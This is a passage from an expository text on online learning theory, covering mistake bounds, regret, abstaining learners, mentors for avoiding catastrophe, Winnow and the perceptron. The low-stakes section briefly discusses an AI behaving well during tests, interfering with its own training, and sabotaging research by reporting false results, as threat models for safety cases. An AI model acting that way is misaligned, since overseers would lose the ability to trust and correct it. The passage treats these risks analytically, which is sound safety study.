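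The learner also has to know k in advance. *Binomial Weighting* suggests giving different values of k different prior weights to avoid this, but notes that the factor of two remains. Filmus and colleagues showed that the best randomised learner makes about half as many mistakes as the bound for binomial weights allows. If that bound is D, the number of mistakes differs from D/2 by at most order √D, and with two experts the difference reaches that order.

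### When the corrections are unreliable

A candidate can appear to be wrong because the person gave a bad correction. In that case it makes sense to count the learner's mistakes against what the person really wanted. Ben-David and colleagues assume that the target is in the class, but that each correction is wrong at random with probability at most γ, where γ is less than 1/2. For a finite class, they show that a learner can keep its expected number of real mistakes to at most

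ln|H| / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))).

With 16 candidates and corrections that are wrong a quarter of the time, the bound is about 21 mistakes, however many rounds there are. Over 1,000 rounds, the person would give about 250 wrong corrections. The learner can therefore make far fewer mistakes than the person correcting it.

This result requires the errors to be random, because consistent errors would teach the learner the wrong rule.

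### Infinite classes

The regret bounds for experts depend on ln N, so they don't apply directly to an infinite class. Ben-David and colleagues found that a finite Littlestone dimension d (the smallest mistake bound in the realizable case) is enough for a regret bound, because they can then construct a finite set of experts that imitates every candidate over T rounds.

Each expert runs Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm and has its own list of at most d rounds. In those rounds, it reverses the algorithm's answer and updates the algorithm as if the reversed answer were right. If any given candidate were the target, the algorithm would make at most d mistakes, so the expert whose list contains exactly the rounds of those mistakes agrees with that candidate every time. There are at most about Tᵈ such lists, so ln N is about d ln T, and the regret is at most √(½ d T ln T). For d = 3 and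 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 372.

An adversary can force a regret of order √(dT). In the apple-sorting example, the foreman shows 3,333 apples of size 4 and tosses a coin to decide each right answer. If most of the answers are "large", he then shows 3,333 apples of size 2, and otherwise 3,333 of size 6. He chooses the size of the last 3,333 apples by the same rule. Any learner is wrong about half the time. But some cut-off agrees with the majority of the coin tosses in all three groups, and on average it makes about 23 fewer errors per group than guessing. The worker's expected regret is therefore about 69, compared with an upper bound of about 106 for eight experts over 10,000 rounds.

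This left a gap of √(ln T) between the general upper and lower bounds. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) closed it by proving that the best possible regret is of order √(dT). The proof connects prediction with random sampling. An inspector keeps a random sample of apples from a stream, and a supplier sees which ones are kept before choosing the size of the next. Even then, the paper shows, a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to estimate how often every candidate predicts "yes", to within ε and with probability at least 1 − δ.

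When d is infinite, as it is for cut-offs on a continuous scale, the inspector's sample can be unrepresentative. The supplier can make each new apple larger than every apple the inspector has kept and smaller than every apple the inspector has passed over. Some cut-off then separates the two groups. If the inspector keeps 1% of the apples, none in the sample are large by this cut-off, although 99% of all the apples are.

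Filmus and colleagues showed that when d is finite, the smallest regret a randomised learner can guarantee is of order √(kd) + d, where k is the number of errors the best candidate makes. This bound depends on k instead of the number of rounds T, so if the best candidate is nearly perfect, regret stays small even over millions of rounds.

### A goal that changes

A person may want the house warm in winter and cool in summer. Each goal is wrong for about half the year, so low regret against the better one helps little. Weighted majority can also be slow to adapt. If an assistant halves the weight of "cool" after each of 200 winter rounds, the weight falls to 1/2²⁰⁰. When summer comes, the assistant makes about 200 mistakes before "cool" catches up.

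Littlestone and Warmuth's solution is to stop reducing a weight once it falls to a small fixed fraction of the total. With eight goals, β = 1/2 and a threshold of 1/80, the assistant makes at most 22 mistakes in each period when one goal fits perfectly. If no goal fits perfectly, each error by the best goal in a period adds about 3.1 to the bound. The assistant doesn't need to know when the periods begin or how many there are.

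In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) developed methods that share weight among experts. The *fixed share* algorithm moves a small fraction α of each expert's weight to the others after every round, so an expert that has done badly keeps enough weight to recover quickly.

Fixed share works because it is equivalent to a vote among all possible sequences of experts. With eight goals, a sequence's prior weight is its probability when each goal has a 1/8 chance of coming first and the sequence switches to any given other goal with probability α/7 in each later round. Over 10,000 rounds there are 8^10,000 such sequences, but fixed share needs only one weight per expert, according to IISc's *Lecture 10 Scribe Notes* (2015).

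If some goal is right in every round and the person changes goals four times, the assistant can use weighted halving on these sequences. It sets the weight of every contradicted goal to zero, then shares some of the remaining weight among all the goals, which brings the eliminated ones back. With α = 4/9,999, the correct sequence has a prior weight of about 1/2⁶⁵, so the assistant makes at most 65 mistakes. The threshold method has a bound of 110 mistakes over the same five periods, but it doesn't need an estimate of how often the goal changes.

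When no sequence is perfect, Herbster and Warmuth compare the learner with the best sequence that has k changes. If the loss in each round is at most 1 and this sequence has total loss L, one of their algorithms has an extra loss of order k log N + k log(L/k), however many rounds there are.

Tracking gives no useful guarantee when a person changes their mind too often. With eight goals and a change every six rounds, the mistake bound derived from the prior weight of the correct sequence of goals exceeds the number of rounds, even with the best α.

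### Low regret and bad help

Charikar accepts that the learner may do badly when all the experts do badly. This is reasonable for his example of predicting share prices, because perhaps nobody could have done better. But when an assistant misjudges what a person wants, the person usually knows what the right action would have been.

Suppose an assistant decides whether to play music for a person who wants silence during phone calls, but all 16 of its candidate goals depend only on the time of day. If the best candidate is wrong in 3,000 of 10,000 rounds, the bound allows the assistant up to 3,121 expected mistakes. Its regret over the best candidate is at most 1.2% of the rounds, but it may do the wrong thing in 31% of them. In the helper-action model, by contrast, regret compares the assistant with one that knows the person's goal, so low regret means few rejected offers.

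The regret bound grows slowly as candidates are added. With 1,000 candidates instead of 16, it rises from 121 to 191. The larger set gives a better overall guarantee if its best candidate makes at least 71 fewer errors over the 10,000 rounds than the best of the 16. But somebody still has to think of a candidate that takes phone calls into account, and the assistant has to be able to tell when the person is on the phone.

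The assistant can tell from its records that something is wrong, because they show how often each candidate disagrees with the corrections, but it can't necessarily tell why. Suppose the best of 16 candidates disagrees with a quarter of the corrections over 10,000 rounds. If that candidate is the person's true goal and the corrections are wrong at random, a suitable learner makes about 21 real mistakes. If the corrections are right and the true goal is not among the candidates, following the best candidate leads to 2,500 real mistakes. Disagreements that cluster in recognisable situations, such as phone calls, suggest that the true goal is missing, but they could also come from a person who consistently gives bad corrections in those situations.

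Regret can also be misleading when the assistant's actions affect later rounds. Alon and colleagues mention navigation apps, which estimate traffic and then change it by redirecting drivers. If an app sends thousands of drivers down a side street, the main road may look like the better choice in hindsight only because those drivers weren't on it. Regret compares the app's choices with the main road as it was that day, not as it would have been if the app had sent everyone there.

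## When a single mistake cannot be undone

Suppose an assistant is clearing a house for someone who wants to keep exactly one of 1,024 boxes, without knowing which one. It keeps each box or sends it to the dump, and after each decision the person says whether it was the right one. Each box corresponds to one possible goal, and until only two goals remain possible, the next box should be dumped under most of them. An assistant that follows the majority therefore makes at most one mistake, which is to throw away the only box the person wanted.

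This assistant does as well as any deterministic learner can when judged by its number of mistakes. Every decision after the mistake is right because the person wants none of the remaining boxes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out a similar flaw in some definitions of regret. These definitions compare a learner's choices with the best ones still open to it, so a learner that has ruined all its options counts as optimal from then on.

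If one mistake can be ruinous, a mistake bound of ten is hardly better than a bound of a thousand, because the first mistake could be the ruinous one. A safer learner has to avoid mistakes altogether or limit how bad each one can be, and both usually require asking for help.

### Learners that may say "I don't know"

In the KWIK framework, described in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know" in each round. Saying "I don't know" counts as an *abstention*, and the learner sees the right answer only after abstaining. One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a chosen limit. The theory bounds the number of abstentions instead of the number of mistakes.

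For a finite class of deterministic candidates, the learner can use the *enumeration algorithm*, which abstains whenever the candidates in the version space disagree. The apple sorter, for example, could ask the foreman about every disputed apple. Each abstention removes at least one candidate, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. With 1,024 candidates, the limit is 1,023 abstentions, compared with ten mistakes for the halving algorithm.

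The gap is so large because the two bounds count different events. The halving algorithm's count goes up only when the majority is wrong, but the enumeration algorithm's goes up whenever the candidates disagree, even if only one differs from the other 1,023. If that one is wrong, the abstention removes only that candidate.

Both extremes occur in the box example. The first box should be kept under one goal and dumped under the other 1,023. An assistant that follows the majority dumps it without asking. An assistant that uses the enumeration algorithm asks first, is told to dump the box, and eliminates one goal. If the wanted box comes last, this second assistant asks 1,023 questions, but it saves the box.

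Any KWIK learner can become a mistake-bounded learner with the same bound by guessing instead of abstaining. Converting a mistake-bounded learner into a KWIK learner can make the bound exponentially larger. With 40 yes-or-no features, FIND-S, the algorithm that learned which sports someone likes, makes at most 41 mistakes. But Li and colleagues note that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2²⁰ (about a million) abstentions for the same kind of rule.

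Other classes need far fewer abstentions. In one of their examples, a bar has 20 regular customers, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner has to predict whether a given group will fight. There are about a million possible groups but only 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so 379 abstentions are enough. Even an infinite class can need only a few. If the target is the distance to an unknown point on a map, three abstentions are enough, because the distances from three places not on one line determine the point.

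The learner abstains more often when feedback is random. To estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, it abstains 1,060 times.

The guarantee of never being wrong also depends on realizability. If the person wants to keep two boxes and every candidate goal allows only one, the surviving goals will eventually all imply dumping something the person wants, and the assistant will dump it without asking.

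### Trading questions for mistakes

A learner that may make even one mistake can abstain far less often. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners that may make up to k mistakes and try to abstain as rarely as possible. Unlike KWIK learners, they see the right answer in every round.

With 1,024 candidates and one permitted mistake, the learner counts how many candidates predict each answer. If the minority has fewer than 32 members, the learner answers with the majority. Otherwise it abstains. Before the mistake, each abstention removes at least 32 candidates, so there are at most 32 abstentions. If the learner makes its mistake, fewer than 32 candidates remain, and it switches to the enumeration algorithm, which abstains fewer than 32 more times. The total number of abstentions is below 64. Adjusting the threshold as candidates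 disappear lowers this bound to about √(2|H|), or 45.

For k permitted mistakes, a similar method abstains at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) times. The table shows the guarantees for 1,024 candidates.

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues compare this with a well-known puzzle: given two identical eggs, find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, using as few drops as possible. Breaking an egg corresponds to making a mistake. In a building with 1,024 floors, about 45 drops are enough.

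If each question costs £1, allowing one mistake limits the total cost to £45 plus the cost of the mistake, while forbidding mistakes limits it to £1,023. The stricter guarantee is therefore better only if a mistake costs more than £978. The box that the person wants to keep may well be worth more than that.

These bounds depend only on the number of candidates, so, like the halving bound, they can be far too high for a particular class. In the boxes example, a learner allowed one mistake never has to abstain. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) adapts Littlestone's dimension to measure how many abstentions a class requires for each permitted number of mistakes.

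Sometimes the learner can choose which kind of mistake to risk. Suppose a guest is allergic to some of 20 ingredients, and a cook has to decide whether each dish is safe. One of the algorithms that Sayedi and colleagues propose works as follows:

- If the dish contains a known allergen, the cook calls it unsafe.
- If every ingredient is known to be harmless, the cook calls it safe.
- If exactly one ingredient is in doubt and the others are harmless, the cook says "I don't know". The answer settles that ingredient.
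- If two or more are in doubt and there is no known allergen, the cook calls the dish unsafe. If this is wrong, all of the doubtful ingredients are harmless.

Each abstention settles at least one ingredient, and each mistake settles at least two. The cook therefore makes at most ten mistakes, and the mistakes and abstentions together never exceed 20. More importantly, the cook never serves a dish with an ingredient that might be an allergen, so every mistake is a safe dish withheld. This works because withholding food is harmless and the guest can say afterwards whether the dish would have been safe.

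### Asking a mentor

In many problems, neither action is harmless and no one tells the learner the right answer. Li and colleagues designed KWIK for learners that can respond to "I don't know" by exploring. In one of their examples, a traveller repeatedly chooses between routes and learns the cost of each stretch of road by using it. A learner that guesses the costs it doesn't know may always take a route that costs 13, although another costs 12. A KWIK learner can tell which costs it does not yet know, assumes they are zero for now, and tries the other route.

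Trying an unknown action makes sense if the worst outcome is an expensive trip, but not if one of two untried actions leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure. Without further information, a learner can't tell which is which, and it gets only one attempt.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore give the learner, or agent, a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a surgical robot. The mentor has a fixed way of acting, or *policy*. In each round, the agent sees the situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes this probability.

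The agent's chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of these probabilities. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The aim is for both this regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. A low average risk would not be enough, because an agent with a 1% risk in every round has only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000 rounds.

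The agent needs some way to apply what it learns from the mentor in one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If the agent is in situation x and copies the action the mentor chose in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's own choice in x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The constant L is the same for all situations, and the agent doesn't have to know it.

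Whether this assumption holds depends on how one measures distance. The 2025 paper gives the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based only on size would violate the assumption, and a suitable measure would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant earlier case, but finding it still requires a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations.

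### Why a mentor is not enough

Even with a mentor and local generalization, safety may require constant supervision. Suppose situations are spread evenly along a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, which local generalization allows when L is 1.

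Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns nothing about at least 9,000 of the sections. It guesses wrong in about half of those, so it takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions, which carry an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000 each. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly avoid it.

Plaut and colleagues use this construction to prove that if the rate of asking falls to zero, worst-case regret approaches its maximum of 1. This holds even if the situations are random and the agent knows them all in advance. The number of sections must grow faster than the number of questions, so that most sections remain unexplored, but more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the small risks add up.

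The construction needs a mentor whose policy could be any combination of actions across the sections. The VC dimension of this class of policies equals the number of sections, which grows without limit as T increases. Ordinary prediction has the same difficulty when every labelling is possible.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension d. A finite VC dimension is enough if each situation is drawn from a probability distribution that the adversary chooses and that isn't too concentrated. This condition, called *smoothness*, prevents the adversary from repeatedly picking situations in the tiny range still in doubt, as the apple foreman did when cut-offs lay on a continuous scale.

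The algorithm combines a weighted vote with a test for unfamiliar situations:

1. The agent replaces the class of policies with a finite list that imitates it closely enough, and gives each policy on the list a weight.
2. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weights of the policies that disagree.
3. In the other rounds, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
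4. If the mentor has shown this action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent takes it. If not, the agent asks.

The vote keeps the number of mistakes low, and the familiarity test limits the damage from each one. If the agent copies an action from a situation at distance r, local generalization limits the added risk to Lr. The expected total added risk is therefore at most the expected number of mistakes times L times the largest distance that still counts as similar.

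When the agent has two possible actions and each situation is described by n numbers, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With n = 1 and a million rounds, these expressions equal 0.01 and 100,000. With n = 10, they equal about 0.52 and 720,000, so the agent would ask in most rounds and still have a weak guarantee. Halving the regret would then take about two million times as many rounds. The theorem shows that an agent can eventually become both safe and self-sufficient, but an agent in a complicated environment may never run long enough to do so.

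The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, low regret means the agent's chance is at most slightly higher. The guarantee also needs some assumption like local generalization. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes, which Plaut and colleagues show is impossible in general, even with smooth situations and a finite VC dimension.

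### Irreversible environments

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve little else. In the 2024 model, the agent's choices are compared with the mentor's on the same sequence of situations. The 2025 paper requires the agent to earn reward in a Markov decision process, where its actions can change which situations it meets. Some states may be impossible to leave, the environment is never reset, and the agent may never see the same state twice. It still has a mentor and local generalization.

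Plaut and colleagues prove their result by building up from a learner with an ordinary mistake bound:

1. They start with Littlestone's learner, which makes at most d mistakes if someone corrects it in every round. They let it ask in only k of T rounds on average, chosen at random, and learn from those answers alone. A mistake can now repeat until the next question, about T/k rounds later, so the expected number of mistakes is at most dT/k.
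2. They add a familiarity test with a distance threshold ε. Each mistake then adds at most Lε to the risk, so the total added risk is at most LεdT/k.
3. They show that the same agent, without any changes, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

For d = 3, 10,000 rounds and 1,000 random questions, the first step limits the expected number of mistakes to 30. If L is 1 and ε is 0.001, the second step limits the total added risk to 0.03. The familiarity test requires more questions, about 2,000 for two actions and situations on a scale of length 1. A mistake bound is therefore still useful when errors cannot be undone, as long as the agent can make each error small.

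The third step is less obvious, because an agent can survive and still do worse than the mentor, either by taking worse actions or by reaching worse states. The agent never observes the risks, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the guarantee from the second step holds for every risk function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose a risk function that represents the probabilities of moving between states, and use it to bound how far the agent's path departs from the mentor's.

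As the number of rounds T grows, the agent's average shortfall in reward and its rate of asking both approach zero. The researchers who proved this believe it is the first such guarantee for irreversible environments with infinitely many states. Like the earlier result, the guarantee is weak in high dimensions. If describing a state takes ten numbers, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks only at a rate of about T^(−1/22).

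### Advisors and imitators

An agent that can only match its mentor is of limited use if the mentor is safe but unskilled. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) shows how an agent can do better. The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses about its environment and advisor, and in each round it can act or delegate the choice to the advisor. The advisor must avoid any action that permanently lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and must have at least some fixed chance ε of taking a nearly optimal action. In chess, for example, the advisor might play mostly mediocre moves, as long as none of them loses the game and it sometimes plays a good one.

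The agent periodically draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and tries to do what would be best if that hypothesis were true. But it takes an action only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor might have taken that action. Such an action is safe because the advisor never does anything catastrophic. If no suitable action passes this test, the agent delegates to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does.

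As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, its average reward approaches the best possible. The proof resembles halving, because each delegation provides at least a certain amount of information on average, and the agent starts with ln N units of uncertainty. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most on the order of (ln N)/(δε), where δ is the probability below which the agent discards a hypothesis. However, δ has to be smaller than 1/N, or the agent would be too likely to discard the true hypothesis. With 1,024 hypotheses and ε = 0.1, the bound is more than 186,000 delegations.

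Kosoy's advisor can be much less skilled than the mentor of Plaut and colleagues, but the agent needs a finite set of states and has to calculate probabilities for its hypotheses. Kosoy also extends the result to environments with *corrupt* states, where neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable. This extension assumes that good behaviour is possible without entering corrupt states and that the advisor never leads the agent into one. Kosoy acknowledges that even this is unrealistic for human advisors. It also rules out the work's original purpose of having AI help prevent catastrophes, because the advisor must already be able to avoid them all.

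*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that only tries to imitate a person. The person may act partly at random, and the environment never resets. The agent considers several of the most probable models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to act instead.

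Suppose three models of a person assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to a left turn, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to a right turn. The agent takes each turn with the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, so it turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks the person with probability 0.3. If all three models assign the same probabilities, it doesn't ask. As long as the true model is among the three, the agent never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the person would.

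Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove, without having to specify which events are dangerous, that events that would be sufficiently unlikely with the person in control remain unlikely with the agent in control. They also show that the cubes of the agent's probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum. The agent therefore asks less and less often, but the number of questions can still grow without limit. For example, if the probability of asking in round t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the expected number of questions would exceed 600 after 100,000 rounds and keep growing.

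The limit on the sum grows at least in proportion to 1/w, where w is the initial probability of the true model. With 1,024 equally likely models, 1/w is 1,024, whereas the halving bound depends on log₂(1/w), which is 10. As with the boxes, acting only when the candidates agree can mean asking about each wrong candidate separately.

### When no single decision matters much

All of these methods need someone to answer questions before the agent acts. In his 2021 essay *Low-stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this isn't always necessary. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only average behaviour matters over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to behave badly in such a situation, training corrects it before the errors add up to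 anything serious.

A bound on total loss is enough in this setting. If an assistant chooses background music and each poor choice mildly annoys someone for a minute, ten mistakes cause ten minutes of annoyance whenever they happen, so there is no need to predict which choices will be wrong. But the condition also fails, even if each decision does little direct harm, when a few decisions could give a system control over important resources or let it interfere with its own training, because nobody could then correct its later mistakes.

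Learners suited to low-stakes decisions can also be used for some high-stakes ones. Suppose an inspector tests a new car in 1,000 simulated emergencies before anyone drives it, and misjudges 10% of the tests. The other 900 judgements may well reveal any serious fault, so the inspector's error rate doesn't imply that the car will fail in 10% of real emergencies. This reasoning fails if the inspector's errors fall on exactly the tests that would have revealed the fault.

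The main objection is that a bad candidate could agree with the target until a mistake does serious harm. Suppose an assistant pays a company's bills. One candidate rule pays each supplier's usual account. Others do the same for every bill under £1 million but send larger payments to the wrong account. After 10,000 small bills, all of these rules are still in the version space because none has made a mistake. If most of them send the first large payment to the same wrong account, a majority vote does too. The assistant has made only one mistake, well within its bound, but removing the bad rules afterwards doesn't recover the money.

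Long testing helps only if it includes cases like those where a mistake would be most harmful. An assistant with a mistake bound of ten that has made three mistakes in testing could still be wrong in the next seven disputed rounds. To rule this out from the bound alone, the company would first have to find cases that cause the other seven mistakes and test the assistant on them. The problem is harder if a candidate is a system with its own aims, which could behave well during tests because errors there would gain it nothing.

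This objection doesn't refute Christiano's argument, because a company that makes million-pound payments is not in a low-stakes situation. He presents low stakes as a special case to solve first and treats rare but disastrous errors as a separate problem. The objection does show that the stakes must be low for every decision the system might face after deployment, and people can't confirm this from a record of harmless decisions.

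An assistant that asks whenever its candidates disagree would ask before making the first large payment. If each bad rule misdirected a different large payment, the assistant might have to ask about every one, as it did with the boxes. An agent using the familiarity test would also ask, but only if its measure of distance distinguished large payments from small ones.

Low stakes also have a central place in a 2025 proposal by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers to help a human judge. The argument rests on four claims:

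- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at debate means that it is mostly honest.
- It won't become significantly less honest during deployment, because training continues.
- The place where it works can tolerate some errors.

The last two claims closely follow Christiano's reasoning. Continued training keeps errors infrequent, and tolerance for errors makes a "mostly honest" agent good enough. Without the fourth claim, the first three would still allow a rare lie that does irreparable damage. The case is therefore more plausible for an agent whose results other researchers can check and repeat than for one that can delete the company's data. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving present it as a sketch that depends on unsolved research problems, including how to ensure that the agent tries a wide enough range of behaviour during training for debate to correct it.

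## When there are too many candidates to list

The guarantees so far limit a learner's mistakes or questions, but not the time it needs to choose an answer. To take a majority vote, or to check whether its candidates disagree, a learner must generally work out every surviving candidate's answer. Some classes allow a shortcut, such as the apple sorter's, which only has to remember the lowest and highest surviving cut-offs because the vote always goes with the middle of that range, but most classes have no such order.

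Suppose an assistant marks each of a person's incoming messages as urgent or not urgent. The person reads every message and corrects every mistake. A message is urgent if it contains at least one of five particular words, and the assistant has a list of 10,000 words that includes those five. In learning theory terms, the target is an "or" of 5 relevant features out of 10,000.

There are about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five words, so the halving algorithm makes at most 59 mistakes. But a computer that checked a billion candidates per second would take 26 years to vote on one message. A supercomputer could manage this vote. With ten relevant words, though, there are about 2.7 × 10³³ candidates, and each vote would take 87 million years even at a billion billion candidates per second.

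The assistant can calculate the first vote without listing every five-word set, because a formula gives the number of sets that share no words with the message. The majority vote is "urgent" if the message has about 1,300 different words or more. Later votes are harder to calculate because each urgent message shows that at least one of its words is relevant, and nobody knows a fast general method for counting the sets that satisfy many overlapping conditions of this kind.

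The same objection applies to an assistant that adds up the weights of a person's possible goals. (Finding the best possible policy can be harder still, as the complexity results for helper actions showed.)

### Crossing out words

The University of Oxford lecture notes *Online Learning, Mistake Bounds, Perceptron Algorithm* describe a learner that needs no vote. The assistant starts with all 10,000 words on its list and marks a message as urgent if it contains any listed word. If the message turns out not to be urgent, the assistant crosses every word in it off the list.

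The five relevant words stay on the list, because they never appear in a message that isn't urgent. So the assistant never misses an urgent message, and each false alarm removes at least one irrelevant word. The assistant can therefore make at most 9,995 mistakes, and a series of one-word messages could cause them all.

If any number of words could be relevant, no deterministic learner could guarantee fewer than 10,000 mistakes, because an adversary could send each word as a separate message and contradict the learner every time. Crossing out words is therefore close to optimal for that larger class, but it doesn't use the fact that only a few words matter.

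### Winnow

Littlestone's 1988 paper introduced an algorithm, Winnow, that does use this fact. It keeps one weight for each feature instead of one for each candidate. With n words, all the weights start at 1, and each round goes as follows:

1. The assistant adds up the weights of the words in the message.
2. If the total is more than n/2, it marks the message as urgent. Otherwise it marks it as not urgent.
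3. If it missed an urgent message, it doubles the weight of every word in that message.
4. If it raised a false alarm, it sets the weight of every word in that message to zero.
5. If it was right, it changes nothing.

With 10,000 words the threshold is 5,000, so at first the assistant marks every message of ordinary length as not urgent. If "hospital" is relevant and keeps appearing in urgent messages that the assistant misses, its weight passes 5,000 after 13 doublings. From then on, the assistant marks any message containing that word as urgent.

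Littlestone proved that Winnow makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes when k words are relevant. Let u be the number of missed urgent messages and v the number of false alarms.

1. A relevant word never loses its weight, because false alarms contain no relevant words.
2. Every missed message contains a relevant word, so each miss doubles the weight of at least one of the k relevant words.
3. The assistant doubles a weight only if the whole message weighs at most n/2, so no weight ever rises above n. Each relevant word can therefore double at most log₂ n times, and u ≤ k log₂ n.
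4. The total weight of all the words starts at n. Each miss adds at most n/2 to it, and each false alarm removes more than n/2. Since the total can't become negative, v ≤ u + 2.
5. The number of mistakes, u + v, is therefore at most 2u + 2, which is at most 2k log₂ n + 2.

For five relevant words out of 10,000, Winnow's bound is 134 mistakes. Littlestone's lower bound based on the VC dimension shows that any deterministic learner can be forced to make at least 50, so Winnow's guarantee is within a factor of three of the best possible. The assistant stores 10,000 numbers and adds up only those for the words in the message. It doesn't need to know how many words are relevant. If it knew there were at most five, though, a threshold of 1,000 would lower the bound to 119.

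Winnow can also learn an "or" of combinations if each combination becomes a feature. For example, a message might be urgent when it contains at least one of five particular pairs of words. There are about 50 million possible pairs, but the mistake bound rises only to 257. The computation grows faster than the bound, because a message of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs.

This version of Winnow can't recover from some wrong corrections. If the person wrongly calls an urgent message a false alarm, the relevant word's weight becomes zero, and later doublings leave it at zero. A variant that halves weights after false alarms avoids this problem.

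### The perceptron

The perceptron is an older algorithm that also keeps one weight per feature, but it changes weights by adding and subtracting. It treats each case as a vector x, with a 1 for each word in the message and a 0 for every other word. Its weight vector w starts at zero. It answers "yes" if w·x is at least 0 and "no" otherwise. After wrongly answering "no", it adds x to w, and after wrongly answering "yes", it subtracts x.

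Its mistake bound depends on two lengths. R is the length of the longest case, and γ is the *margin*, which measures how clearly the target separates the two answers. More precisely, there must be a vector u of length 1 for which u·x is at least γ whenever the right answer is "yes" and at most −γ whenever it is "no". Kakade, in *Mistake Bound Model, Halving Algorithm, Linear Classifiers, & Perceptron*, proves the bound by following w:

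1. Each mistake increases w·u by at least γ, so after M mistakes w·u ≥ Mγ.
2. Each mistake increases the squared length of w by at most R². The new vector is w plus or minus x, and its squared length is the old one, plus the squared length of x, plus a cross term. The cross term is never positive, because w gave the wrong answer on x. After M mistakes, the length of w is therefore at most R√M.
3. Since u has length 1, w·u can't exceed the length of w. Therefore Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives M ≤ (R/γ)².

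The bound applies to an infinite class of rules because the margin excludes cases arbitrarily close to the boundary. An adversary needs such cases to force endless mistakes on a continuous cut-off.

To apply this to the messages, we can give each one an extra feature that is always 1. The target then adds 1 for each relevant word and subtracts ½, so urgent messages score at least ½ and all others score −½. The weight vector has length √5.25, so the margin is 0.5/√5.25, or about 0.22. A message of s different words has length √(s + 1). The perceptron therefore makes at most 21(s + 1) mistakes, or 2,121 if no message has more than 100 different words.

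| Method | Bound for 10,000 words | Bound for a million words | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 59 | 92 | Every surviving set of five words |
| Winnow | 134 | 201 | One weight per word |
| Perceptron, at most 100 words per message | 2,121 | 2,121 | One weight per word |
| Crossing out words | 9,995 | 999,995 | A list of words |

For an "or" of a few features, whether the perceptron or Winnow has the better guarantee depends mainly on how many features are present in each case. If the assistant sees only subject lines of up to five words, the perceptron's bound is 126, slightly below Winnow's, but Winnow's is lower for longer messages. Littlestone cites experiments by Hampson and Volper in which a classical perceptron's mistakes grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

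The Oxford notes give an example in which every feature is active every time. Each day, n analysts predict whether the market will rise or fall, and the majority vote of a fixed group of k of them is always right. The perceptron's mistake bound is nk. With 10,000 analysts and a group of five, that is 50,000 mistakes, whereas halving would make at most 59.

In return, the perceptron works for any rule that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, including rules with negative weights, as long as the margin isn't too small. With two features, cases no longer than 1 and a margin of 0.001, its bound is a million mistakes. Kakade shows that halving over a fine grid of possible weights would make at most 25. The grid would have about 64 million points, and its size grows exponentially with the number of features. (The ellipsoid method gives an efficient variant.)

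### Predicting meetings in the 1990s

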